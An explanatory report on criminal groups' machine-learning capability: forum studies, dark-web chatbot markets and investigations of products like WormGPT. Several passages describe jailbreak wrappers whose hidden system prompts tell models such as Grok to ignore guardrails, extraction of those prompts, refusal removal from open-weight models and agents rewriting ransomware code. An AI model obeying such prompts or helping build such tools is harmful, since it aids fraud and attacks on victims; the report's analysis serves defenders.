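# What criminal groups can do with machine learning: the evidence

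## What counts as in-house machine-learning capability

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are chatbots that write fluent text and working code, and programs that clone voices or swap faces in videos. Criminals use all of these, but a group can do so without in-house capability, which means skill held by its own members rather than bought from a supplier. A fraud ring can rent machine learning from a company, steal access to it, or download it for free. It can also advertise machine learning it doesn't have.

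Whether a group runs its own model or uses a commercial one determines who can cut off its access. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies using two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS, who obtained a copy of his working files, found that he typed vague requests and left most of the technical work to the models. The two companies could have closed his accounts as soon as they noticed him. A group that runs a model on its own computers has no such account, so anyone who wants to stop it has to work with the banks and the victims instead.

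### Models, weights and training

A model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, pictures or sound as numbers and produces a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of a connection is called a weight, or parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The file of saved weights is, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has it and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

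Training sets the values of a model's weights. The computer makes a prediction on an example, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and broadest stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images, to change what it does. It costs far less because the original developer has already paid for the broad training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the cost further by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

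Companies release models as either closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and alter them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer who releases a model openly permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledges the same about its own open models in the *gpt-oss model card*.

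A group can download a model's weights and use them for years without getting any closer to training a similar model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

### The capability ladder

The ladder has six rungs, and a group stands on the highest one that its own members can manage.

1. Using a chatbot. This takes one person who can type, a phone or laptop, no data, and at most a monthly subscription. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a holiday is on this rung.

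2. Building software on someone else's model. One competent programmer is enough. The program sends requests to a model company's servers and does something with the answers, and the money goes on fees for use. A shop's customer-service chatbot usually works like this. The simplest product of this kind is a wrapper, which passes the user's requests to another company's model and presents the answers as its own.

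3. Running an open-weight model oneself. This needs somebody who can administer a server, and a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does the arithmetic. OpenAI, in *Introducing gpt-oss*, put the requirement for its smaller open model at 16 GB of memory, which a good home computer has, and for the larger one at a single GPU with 80 GB, which is data-centre equipment. Still no training data. A lawful example is AISI's own Model Transparency team, whose research requires access to the weights.

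4. Fine-tuning a model. Here data becomes the scarce input: a set of good examples of the wanted behaviour, in a consistent format. Computing costs little. In *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, priced a job on a very small model at about 30 cents and one on a model of three to seven billion parameters at $15 to $40. The owner of a small startup describes in *Building FinOptix-14B* how he or she adapted a 14-billion-parameter open model to audit cloud-computing bills on one GPU.

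5. Training one's own model. The range here is huge. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers; Mozilla describes both. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and takes specialised staff and data on the scale of the internet.

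6. Inventing new methods. This needs trained researchers, years that may yield nothing, and computing power to spend on experiments that fail. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, came out of Google in 2017.

The rungs don't rise evenly in difficulty. Training a small filter that sorts emails into two groups is a student exercise, but it strictly belongs on rung five, above fine-tuning a large language model. So a report that a gang "trained its own AI" means little unless we know what kind of model it was and how big.

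A higher rung does not always bring independence either. According to RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide from Stanford, a customer who fine-tunes one of OpenAI's closed models can use the result only through OpenAI's API. A group could therefore do rung-four work and still lose the fine-tuned model if it lost its account. An add-on trained for an open model, by contrast, is a file that runs anywhere. But a group that pays a hosting company to run an open-weight model also depends on its account, and is on rung two.

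Rung four is also weaker proof of expertise than it used to be. In a demonstration, Hugging Face gave a one-sentence request to a coding agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step. The agent checked the data, chose the hardware, wrote the training script and monitored the run. The company said that "what used to be a specialized skill" now takes a conversation. Investigators who find a fine-tuned model on a seized server can conclude that somebody completed the fine-tuning, but not that anyone in the group understood it or could repeat it without a rented agent.

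Attacking other people's models is a different skill, and the scale of in-house capability doesn't include it. Such attacks include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse), injection attacks (feeding false video or images into an identity check in place of the camera's picture) and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them). Some of this work requires real mathematics, but much of it takes only patience and a copied prompt. A person can be very good at it without being able to train a model.

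### How good the downloadable models are

The value of rung three depends on how good the downloadable models are, and in late 2026 they are nearly as good as the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models with 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

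Open-weight models probably lag further behind on hacking skills. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI measured four to seven months for models released up to June. All such figures may understate the lag. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

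Even the longest of these lags matters little to a fraudster, because a model that was among the best last winter writes persuasive messages about as well as anyone needs. Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model either. Gangs therefore have little reason to reach rung five for anything involving text. A gang without its own language model may have decided that training one would waste money.

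It is therefore surprising that so few groups seem to have reached even the third rung. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require expertise and computing power. Size is part of the reason, since the open models close to the leading ones are too large for a home computer. Amazon Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, roughly nine times as many as the larger of the OpenAI models above.

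### Users and suppliers

The five kinds of group in the evidence differ in what they could plausibly build. Scam-compound syndicates run guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where many workers, some of them trafficked, carry out online fraud. These syndicates have payrolls and could hire engineers. Data-theft and ransomware crews break into networks, copy or lock the files and demand payment, and they usually include people who already write software. Lone fraudsters are limited to what one person can learn or buy. State-linked groups that steal for revenue, especially North Korea's, can train staff for years before the work has to bring in money. Suppliers sell tools to the other four.

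Observers can easily credit a user with a supplier's skill. Suppose one developer fine-tunes a model and sells access to 500 fraudsters. The developer is on rung four and the fraudsters are on rung one, but a bank that receives the output will see 500 apparently sophisticated attackers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that criminal technology has generally come from standalone specialists who serve the wider criminal market, as with the encrypted phone network Encrochat, rather than from established crime groups. They also cite an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which 212 services selling access to jailbroken language models shared eight backends.

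Many suppliers rent the models they use, so a model company that bans a supplier also cuts off its customers. Supplier and user can be hard to tell apart, since a syndicate may employ its own developer or own the firm that writes its software. In such cases it helps to ask who pays the developer and who would keep the code if the two sides fell out.

Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and concluded that essentially nobody in that world could develop a leading language model. This is strong evidence about the small and medium-sized operators who talk on forums. The study excluded serious organised crime and state groups, so we can conclude little from it about the syndicates that run scam compounds or about North Korea.

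### Four grades of evidence

Claims about criminal skill arrive in very different states of proof, and four grades are enough to sort them.

The weakest evidence of in-house capability is a seller's claim. Anyone can advertise a "custom-trained" criminal model, and few buyers can check whether it is one. The next weakest is an observer's inference, as when a security company sees unusually fluent scam messages and concludes that a special model wrote them. An ordinary chatbot might have produced the same text. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

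Code or logs are much better evidence. An analyst who has a program can see which model it calls and whether its developers trained anything. OALABS had this kind of material on the man in Addis Ababa. Proof in court is the strongest evidence, because an opponent has had the chance to contest it. But courts seldom need to decide anything about machine learning, since a prosecutor can win a conviction for fraud by face-swapped video without establishing who trained the face-swapping model.

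The grade therefore applies to each statement about skill, not to a case as a whole. The security company Sysdig reported that in the JadePuffer attack of 2026, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware operation. Sysdig timed one agent rewriting its attack code in 31 seconds, which is an observation from the attack itself. A Sysdig specialist was making an inference when he or she told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. Walton noted that the attacker had failed to encrypt the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery, and that the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom.

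Laboratory experiments get no grade because they test what a model makes possible and involve no criminals. Hughes and colleagues consider them a poor guide to what criminals adopt, because experienced researchers with good equipment can do many things that a working criminal has neither the means nor a commercial reason to try.

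## What criminals write and sell on underground forums

Underground forums are message boards where people trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice under pseudonyms. Suppliers advertise on them, customers complain, and beginners ask for help. Researchers can therefore compare what sellers say about a product with what buyers managed to do with it. In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues published the fullest study of AI on these forums, which they have since extended.

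### How the Cambridge study worked

The forum archive, CrimeBB, belongs to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and goes back more than 15 years. The researchers searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "machine learning" and kept the threads that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

Topic modelling gave an overview of the threads. A program converts each thread into a list of numbers, so that threads about similar things get similar numbers, and then looks for dense clusters. It found 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and the AI topics never passed 100 threads a month. The method misses a lot, though. On one site with six boards devoted to AI, the program left 43.7% of the threads outside every topic.

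The close reading is stronger evidence. Two researchers read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 drawn at random across the topics, and 2,603 that a small open-weight model had identified as about coding with AI. One of the two also went through more than 20,000 other discussions. The model's selection over-represented long, detailed threads on AI coding, which were rare in the random samples, and the researchers write that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture.

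That bias affects the newest part of the study. The extended version includes 175,290 threads, up to 10 July 2026, but its close reading covered only 575, and the model had picked 548 of those. The study's most confident statement, that the researchers had no evidence of major structural disruption, still applies only up to the end of 2025. The study is therefore a good guide to the years before the 2026 models, but it provides only weak evidence of what people have done with those models.

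### Who gets something out of AI

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that chatbots let people with no training produce working attacks. Many people had feared this, and beginners seemed to have the most to gain from a tool that writes code on request. But beginners could already download ready-made scripts, which worked better for them than "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program in plain language and accepting whatever code comes back. One forum member explained that without a basic grasp of code, you can't tell which part has broken or what to ask the chatbot to fix. Many newcomers also join a forum for the company and want to learn hacking from other hackers, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

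People who could already program did benefit in routine ways, such as asking a chatbot about an error message instead of searching the web. One member had spent an hour trying ten downloaded scripts before ChatGPT wrote one that listed his emails correctly on the first try. Most of the success stories similarly came from lawful jobs and hobby projects. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. When a member posted a method for disguising malware with code from the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that if this was the competition, a security analyst would need to work only an hour a day.

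Someone who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers argue that a proven method also brings status and customers on a forum, so guides and paid services should have appeared, as they had with earlier tools. They did appear in the few areas where AI was making money. This argument is persuasive for people who sell to strangers, but weaker for a crew that keeps its methods to itself. The evidence supports placing the ordinary forum member on rung one of the capability ladder, using a chatbot, and not much higher.

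### "Dark AI" and the effect of guardrails

Until late 2024, developers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots on most of the major forums. They said these chatbots would answer anything, often because they had retrained them on hacking material. Threads about these products contained many requests for free access, a lot of speculation about the future, and complaints that the code didn't work. Some members excitedly posted transcripts in which the chatbot talked about illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues think the excitement was largely a shared pastime. People who said they had built one of the best-known products conceded when they closed it that a jailbroken ChatGPT was as good.

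Talk of Dark AI has declined since early 2024, but sellers still launch new products. The security company Sophos found a service called Luciferus on sale by subscription in September 2026 (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, 2026).

Most of the discussion moved to jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots. After late 2024, members mainly complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working after a few days or a week. Some switched to running open-weight models on their own machines, where old jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but they found these models slower and much less useful. The researchers, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse) hold back low-skilled criminals at scale. A determined person can get round them, but these criminals earn so little per victim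 that the extra effort wipes out their profit.

There is also evidence of a paid trade in fake nude images of real women. One seller charged $1 a picture in 2023. Few customers would pay for these pictures if any public image generator produced them on request, so their price might be a rough measure of how well guardrails work.

However, this argument depends on the downloadable alternatives being poor, and most of these posts predate the open-weight models that are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. A refusal from a commercial chatbot probably hinders a criminal less than it did in 2024, at least if he can afford the hardware.

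### Where AI changed the business

The clearest changes were in spam and low-value fraud. Some forum members make a living by building websites, pushing them up Google's rankings and collecting advertising money. They now fill template sites with generated text. One described scraping a list of local doctors and having a model turn each entry into sentences, so that hundreds of thin pages looked like real content. Members also complained that Google's AI summaries were reducing their traffic, so they needed more pages to earn the same amount.

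Operators of social media bots also use language models to make every message slightly different, because platforms detect bots partly by looking for repeated wording and regular timing. Avoiding detection in this way was already a core skill on the forums before ChatGPT, so AI helped people who were already skilled.

Romance scammers used AI to hold more conversations at once and to create photographs and voices for invented people. One forum member said he answered messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, held video calls with live face-swapping. This is his own account, and existing software would be enough to do what he describes. Others reported that AI was hurting the trade. They said lonely men were talking to chatbots instead, and the remaining customers had become so wary of fakes that a real woman was worth more than before.

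Hughes and colleagues found almost no first-hand discussion of voice or video fraud against companies. Forum members mostly discussed news reports of it. The researchers suspect that more professional operations commit this fraud and don't talk about it on open forums.

### Why this market buys rather than builds

The researchers judge the evidence against two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, someone packages a whole gang's work into largely autonomous software and sells it to individuals as a source of passive income. This would change the industry as much as the shift in the 2000s from buying tools to renting them as services. In "Vibercrime", criminals adopt coding assistants piecemeal. Skilled people work somewhat faster, many newcomers sell fragile software that they don't understand, and the business models stay the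 same.

Up to 2025, the forums looked much more like Vibercrime, and the researchers think even this word may exaggerate the disruption. They saw faint signs of the other scenario among the bot operators, who use their own automation against the platforms' detection systems.

They explain this in economic terms, treating the criminal underground as a collection of small technology start-ups in unusually bad conditions. Unlike a lawful start-up, a criminal one has no investors to pay for researchers through several years of losses. It also has nobody to protect it from rivals, the police may close it at any time, and lawful technology companies compete for its best people. New technology therefore comes from universities, companies and governments, and criminals adapt it once it is mature.

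The reward for inventing something would also be small. Most cybercrime runs on ready-made code, so programming has seldom limited a gang's income. The hard parts are finding customers, replacing banned accounts and laundering stolen money. A fraud gang that spent a year training an excellent language model would still have to do all three.

Forum members give similar reasons. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a Russian-language thread in which someone asked why nobody had built a proper "AI hacker". Others replied that such a model would need to process far more text at once than existing models could, would still give false answers, and would cost more than most criminals could afford. The case of the hacker in Addis Ababa shows that the technical objections are now out of date. But it strengthens the economic one, because he got that capability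 by opening an account rather than building a model.

Hughes and colleagues cite research in which people who trade child sexual abuse material were fine-tuning models (rung four) with LoRA, partly to get round the makers' built-in restrictions. This suggests that lack of ability is not the only reason other criminals rarely fine-tune. No supplier would sell these offenders what they wanted, whereas fraudsters can usually get what they need from a mainstream chatbot.

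### What was on sale in 2026

Security companies also read the forums, and their reports cover 2026 better than the Cambridge study does. However, the companies mostly select striking posts and don't say how typical these are.

Reports differ on which models criminals prefer. ReliaQuest sees a lasting shift towards uncensored models, which are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Forum members exchange ranked lists of them and name Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. They accept weaker answers because the model runs privately, behaves predictably and can't disappear with a banned account. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that free tools and stolen access to commercial services often remain the default at the cheap end of the market. Both can be true, because a popular list of uncensored models shows that many people are interested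 in rung three, running a model oneself, but doesn't show how many have done it.

Much of the trade is in access to commercial models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two new sellers of discounted access, one of whom offered API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid account. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The tool's developer is on rung two, building software on someone else's model, while the keys' owners pay for the usage. Sellers also offer accounts in the programmes that AI companies run for vetted security professionals, where the models refuse fewer requests, but ReliaQuest could not confirm that these accounts were real.

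Finished products cost from a few dollars to several thousand. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found general-purpose models being sold as specialised "hacker AI", according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

| Offer | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sold under the old WormGPT name | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
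| General-purpose model sold as "hacker AI" | $60–700 | Kommersant |
| Account from a programme for vetted security professionals | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| Face-swapping software for images and video | $800 | ReliaQuest |
| Custom-built AI product | $1,500 to over $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices, and Rapid7 warns that they change with police action, fraud and rebranding. Many people who sign up never pay. One service whose code leaked had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had bought access. Still, the prices roughly indicate what kind of work sellers are offering. The computing for a small fine-tuning job is cheap, so somebody who charges $8,000 for a custom product is mainly selling labour. No seller could recover the cost of training a leading model from $15 subscriptions.

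Rapid7 concluded that most products do not appear to use a model that criminals trained from scratch. Sellers typically use jailbreaks, wrappers around commercial services, or open-weight models with some fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would put a few suppliers on rung four, but Rapid7's account includes no training files or code to prove that they did it.

Buyers also advertise for staff. Sophos has noticed more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with AI specialists, including prompt engineers, who write instructions for chatbots. ReliaQuest found requests for help with an AI call centre, face-swapping and "model production", some of which drew several replies. Such an advertisement is fairly good evidence that the buyer lacks the skill, but a group might acquire it in-house if the specialist stays.

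Some sellers claim to have their own machine-learning technology. On 25 March 2026 a member called Snow announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen corporate data, and said that machine learning would sort the files, discard the junk and pick out what buyers might want. Sophos had not validated this claim. Snow had written more than 400 posts over four years and received more than 600 positive reactions, so other members evidently trusted Snow, but their trust isn't evidence of how the software works. The claim is also modest, because, as Rapid7 notes, any capable general model can summarise stolen documents and find the valuable ones. Leak Bazaar could therefore do everything Snow described from rung two.

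In April, another seller, ApexDev, announced Apex AI on a forum and claimed that it wrote several kinds of malware and learned patterns from logs. Two days earlier, the administrator of a different forum had presented PolyEngine, a tool for hiding malware from security software, and said he had refined it with Anthropic's coding assistant. Sophos found almost identical wording, with a link to public code, in a post that someone else had made on X the day before the administrator's. Forum members give weight to what an administrator says, but this one seems to have copied at least the description of his tool.

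### Why counts of posts don't measure skill

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the largest figure, more than 22 million posts between January and June 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. Software identified these posts in a huge collection of forum messages and chat channels. The figure shows that the subject is popular, but not how many people are involved, because one automated account that repeats an advertisement every ten minutes produces about 26,000 posts in six months. Flashpoint notes that these channels are heavily spammed. The total also includes beginners asking for a free chatbot and misses suppliers who fine-tune models without posting about it. Estimating the number of people would require at least the number of separate authors, the total number of posts searched and the software's error rate.

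*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers every post and comment made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. Of the 373,024 messages, 1,102 (0.30%) mentioned AI. The hacking community produced 682 of these, and the two communities concerned with attacking banks and laundering the proceeds produced eight in total.

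In the same data, mentions of AI rose about twentyfold, from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards, which could support an alarming headline. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, but even in the hacking community only about one message in a hundred mentioned it. Their count is probably somewhat low because their search terms left out DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, but adding those would hardly turn 0.30% into a large share. Pogorelec reports Bitsight's finding that talk of AI agents rose by 67%, but without a starting figure this doesn't show how common such talk is.

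Even the direction of a trend is hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of Dark AI decline and took this as a sign that the products had disappointed people. Discussion of automated article writing also declined, but they took that as a sign of success, since members had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to ask. Both interpretations are plausible, but they depend on what the threads said, because the counts alone could not distinguish disappointment from success. Some of the discussion isn't about crime. From mid-2025, more and more forum members worried that AI would take their programming jobs, and Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports the same anxiety about criminal work.

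### What stays off the forums

Public forum posts show only what people are willing to tell strangers. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) uses the complete leaked database of the forum nulled.io, which includes private messages as well as public posts from January 2015 to May 2016. In the study, a language model classified roughly a quarter of about 121,000 opening posts as openly criminal and 41% as grey, meaning that they might or might not serve a crime.

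Members who wrote more grey posts were the most likely to have sent a private message, ahead of those who wrote openly criminal posts and well ahead of those who wrote harmless ones. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that sellers stay vague in public to attract customers without incriminating themselves. They did not analyse the content of the private messages, and the data are ten years old. Still, if members were this careful about trading stolen game accounts in 2015, a group with a valuable fraud system is unlikely to describe it in an open thread today.

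Flashpoint goes further, arguing that criminals already run customised models on their own machines and no longer need to ask for help or buy access in public. If so, forum members would post less as they became more skilled, and the Cambridge argument from silence would fail. But Flashpoint is inferring this, since posts and chat messages cannot show what runs on a private computer, and it sells the monitoring that it recommends as the remedy. Rapid7 saw mostly wrappers, adapted models and stolen accounts in the same half-year.

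The disagreement matters most for organised crime and states, which the Cambridge study left out. A scam syndicate with its own staff does not need to look for a programmer on Dread, so someone has to obtain its software to find out what it can build.

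## Criminal chatbots taken apart

Since 2023, several research teams have obtained products that sellers advertise as criminal language models and tried to identify the model inside. When they succeeded, they almost always found a model that someone other than the seller had made. The seller's work ranged from writing a paragraph of instructions to, possibly, some fine-tuning.

### Three ways to build one

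The simplest product is a wrapper around a commercial model, with a jailbreak built in. The customer types a request, the seller's software adds a hidden system prompt that tells the model how to behave, and the model writes the answer. The system prompt contains the jailbreak, so the customer doesn't have to find one. Building this is rung-two work, and the product lasts only as long as the seller's account.

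A seller can avoid that risk by running an uncensored open-weight model on a private server. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals by training it further or editing the weights directly. Hobbyists have done this to many models and posted the results for free. A seller who downloads one and runs it on a server is on rung three.

More ambitious sellers claim to have fine-tuned a model on malware, phishing messages or stolen data. If the claim is true, they are on rung four.

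Customers can't easily tell these products apart, because each one is a chat window that answers questions a mainstream chatbot refuses. To tell them apart, investigators read the product's code if they can get it, watch which servers it contacts, try to extract its system prompt, or compare its answers with those of known models. These methods are good at exposing a wrapper but much worse at detecting fine-tuning, because a model with a long system prompt can behave just like one with extra training.

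### The first products, in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) used all of these methods in *Malla*. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums, up to October 2023, and found 14 services that sold language models for crime. They also collected 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two lawful sites where anyone can publish a chatbot. The 212 "services" that Hughes and colleagues cite combine both groups, but only the 14 were commercial products from the underground.

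The team got working copies of nine of the 14 chatbots. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code that included the names of the OpenAI models they called. EscapeGPT ran on a website, and the messages between the browser and the server contained a label for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. XXXGPT ran on Poe, where its page listed the model.

For three services the evidence was less direct, so the team compared writing styles. They put the same requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers, and trained a small program to recognise which model had written each one. The program scored 87% in tests, and its results for the three services agreed with the other evidence. However, it could only choose among those six models, so it would have matched a home-made model to whichever of them it most resembled.

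Six of the seven services whose models the team identified used OpenAI models. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT didn't contain a jailbreak, because the older OpenAI models they called seldom refused anything. Only FreedomGPT used an open-weight model. The model was labeled Liberty, but the download link led to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, which was already available to anyone. The remaining two products, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts.

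OpenAI accidentally confirmed part of this when it retired two old models on 4 January 2024. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT stopped working, which would not have happened if they had run on their own models.

Lin and colleagues couldn't examine the most famous products. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the team's money and delivered nothing, and the seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused the sale. The team therefore can't rule out that one of these products had its own model, although a seller could take payment without having one.

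A higher price did not buy a better model either. BadGPT cost $120 a month and performed worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The team also asked the nine services for programs that would exploit two known software flaws. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. These results show how little the sellers had added, but they are no guide to what such products can do now, because the models of 2023 are long out of date.

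### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT made the idea of a criminal chatbot famous. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, gives its history. A seller with the alias Last began work on it in February 2023, announced it on Hack Forums in March and released it in June. It cost €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs publicly identified the person behind the alias. The makers closed WormGPT the same day and blamed the media attention.

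WormGPT was a small business. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to its cryptocurrency addresses, worth $28,325 in total. The last arrived on 12 September, five weeks after the service closed.

Simonovich says WormGPT used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data, much of it about malware. The researchers who paid for a copy never received one, so they could not check this claim.

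GPT-J also appears in the forum post whose writers conceded that a jailbroken ChatGPT was as good as their own product. Hughes and colleagues date the post to the second quarter of 2024 and quote it with the product's name masked and the wording altered to protect the writers. The writers called their product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said it ran on GPT-J 6B, from which anyone could get similar results. The product may well be WormGPT, since the model and the complaints about the press both match, but the masked name makes this uncertain.

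If an outsider could do as well with a free copy of GPT-J, any fine-tuning had achieved very little. The makers had a motive to play the product down, because they felt press coverage was harming them, but their account fits what investigators found in similar products.

Other sellers soon took over the name. Simonovich got access to two later WormGPTs, both chatbots on the messaging service Telegram. A seller called keanu had advertised one of them in February 2025. Its responses revealed that it ran on Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Simonovich extracted a system prompt that told Grok to ignore its guardrails. A few days later, the seller had added an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

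The other WormGPT came from a seller called xzin0vich, whose Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. Its system prompt included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot's answers also included technical details that match Mixtral. Simonovich concluded with high confidence that it ran on Mixtral and thought the seller had probably fine-tuned it on illicit data.

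The first conclusion is reasonable, although chatbots do make mistakes about themselves. The evidence for fine-tuning is much weaker. A seller who had trained the model to behave like WormGPT would have had less need to tell it not to behave like Mixtral. We also don't know whether the seller ran Mixtral on a private server (rung three) or rented access from a hosting company (rung two).

Unit 42 tested another successor, WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. It wrote a simple ransomware script and a ransom note on request. Its developers would not say whether they had fine-tuned a model. Unit 42 presents WormGPT 4 as a purpose-built malicious model, but the test shows only that the product will help with crime, because a jailbroken commercial model could have produced the same script and note.

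Rapid7 concluded in 2026 that the current WormGPTs share no code with the original and are often basic wrappers. Its two examples of underlying models, Grok and Mixtral, are the ones Simonovich identified, so this may not be independent confirmation.

### The market since 2025

Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, reviewed the whole market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. New brands were appearing less often, and a handful of established sellers had lasted. Most of them sold what the researchers call "jailbreak-as-a-service", access to a commercial model with the jailbreak already in place. The researchers found no models that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own infrastructure.

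The researchers looked most closely at Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month. Its seller insisted that it ran on local machines, but the researchers found strong signs that it sent requests to one or more mainstream models, from companies such as Google, by a route that hid their destination. They also describe Xanthorox as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini. If that is right, the seller had done rung-four work on a closed model.

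KawaiiGPT is a free chatbot that its maker describes as a custom-built model. Unit 42 reported this claim without deciding whether it was true. Ciancaglini and Sancho identified KawaiiGPT as a wrapper that relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2. Unit 42's testers often had the program running within five minutes, which supports that finding because it would be quick for software that had to download a large model first.

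Some sellers now seek investors as well as subscribers. On one site that uses the WormGPT name, the sellers say they have raised more than $3 million from 147 people to build a "next-generation" model without restrictions. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt the figure, which is about a hundred times what Lin and colleagues traced to the original WormGPT. Even if the sellers have the money, it is far too little to train a leading model from scratch.

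Little had changed by mid-2026. In ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), researchers at another security company say they traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active criminal AI tools. The tools were sold through pricing pages and checkouts, like ordinary software, and ran on models that their operators rented from mainstream providers. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, an article about the same research, says that genuinely custom-trained criminal models are rare.

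Dependence on a provider also limits malware that uses a model to generate new code while it runs. Ciancaglini and Sancho list five such programs, four of which used a model on someone else's servers. The provider can disable these programs by cancelling their API keys. The fifth avoided this by downloading an 11 GB model onto each infected computer, which a victim's security staff would probably notice. Researchers at New York University had written this fifth program as a demonstration. It looked like a real criminal advance when the security company ESET found it in August 2025, but the researchers published a paper two days later explaining its origin.

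### What LoRA makes cheap

Wrappers are popular because they are easy to build, but fine-tuning has become easy too, largely because of LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a typical size in a medium-sized model, contains 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. During training, the computer usually also has to store each weight's latest correction and two running averages, which adds about 50 million numbers for this matrix alone. The model may have a couple of hundred matrices.

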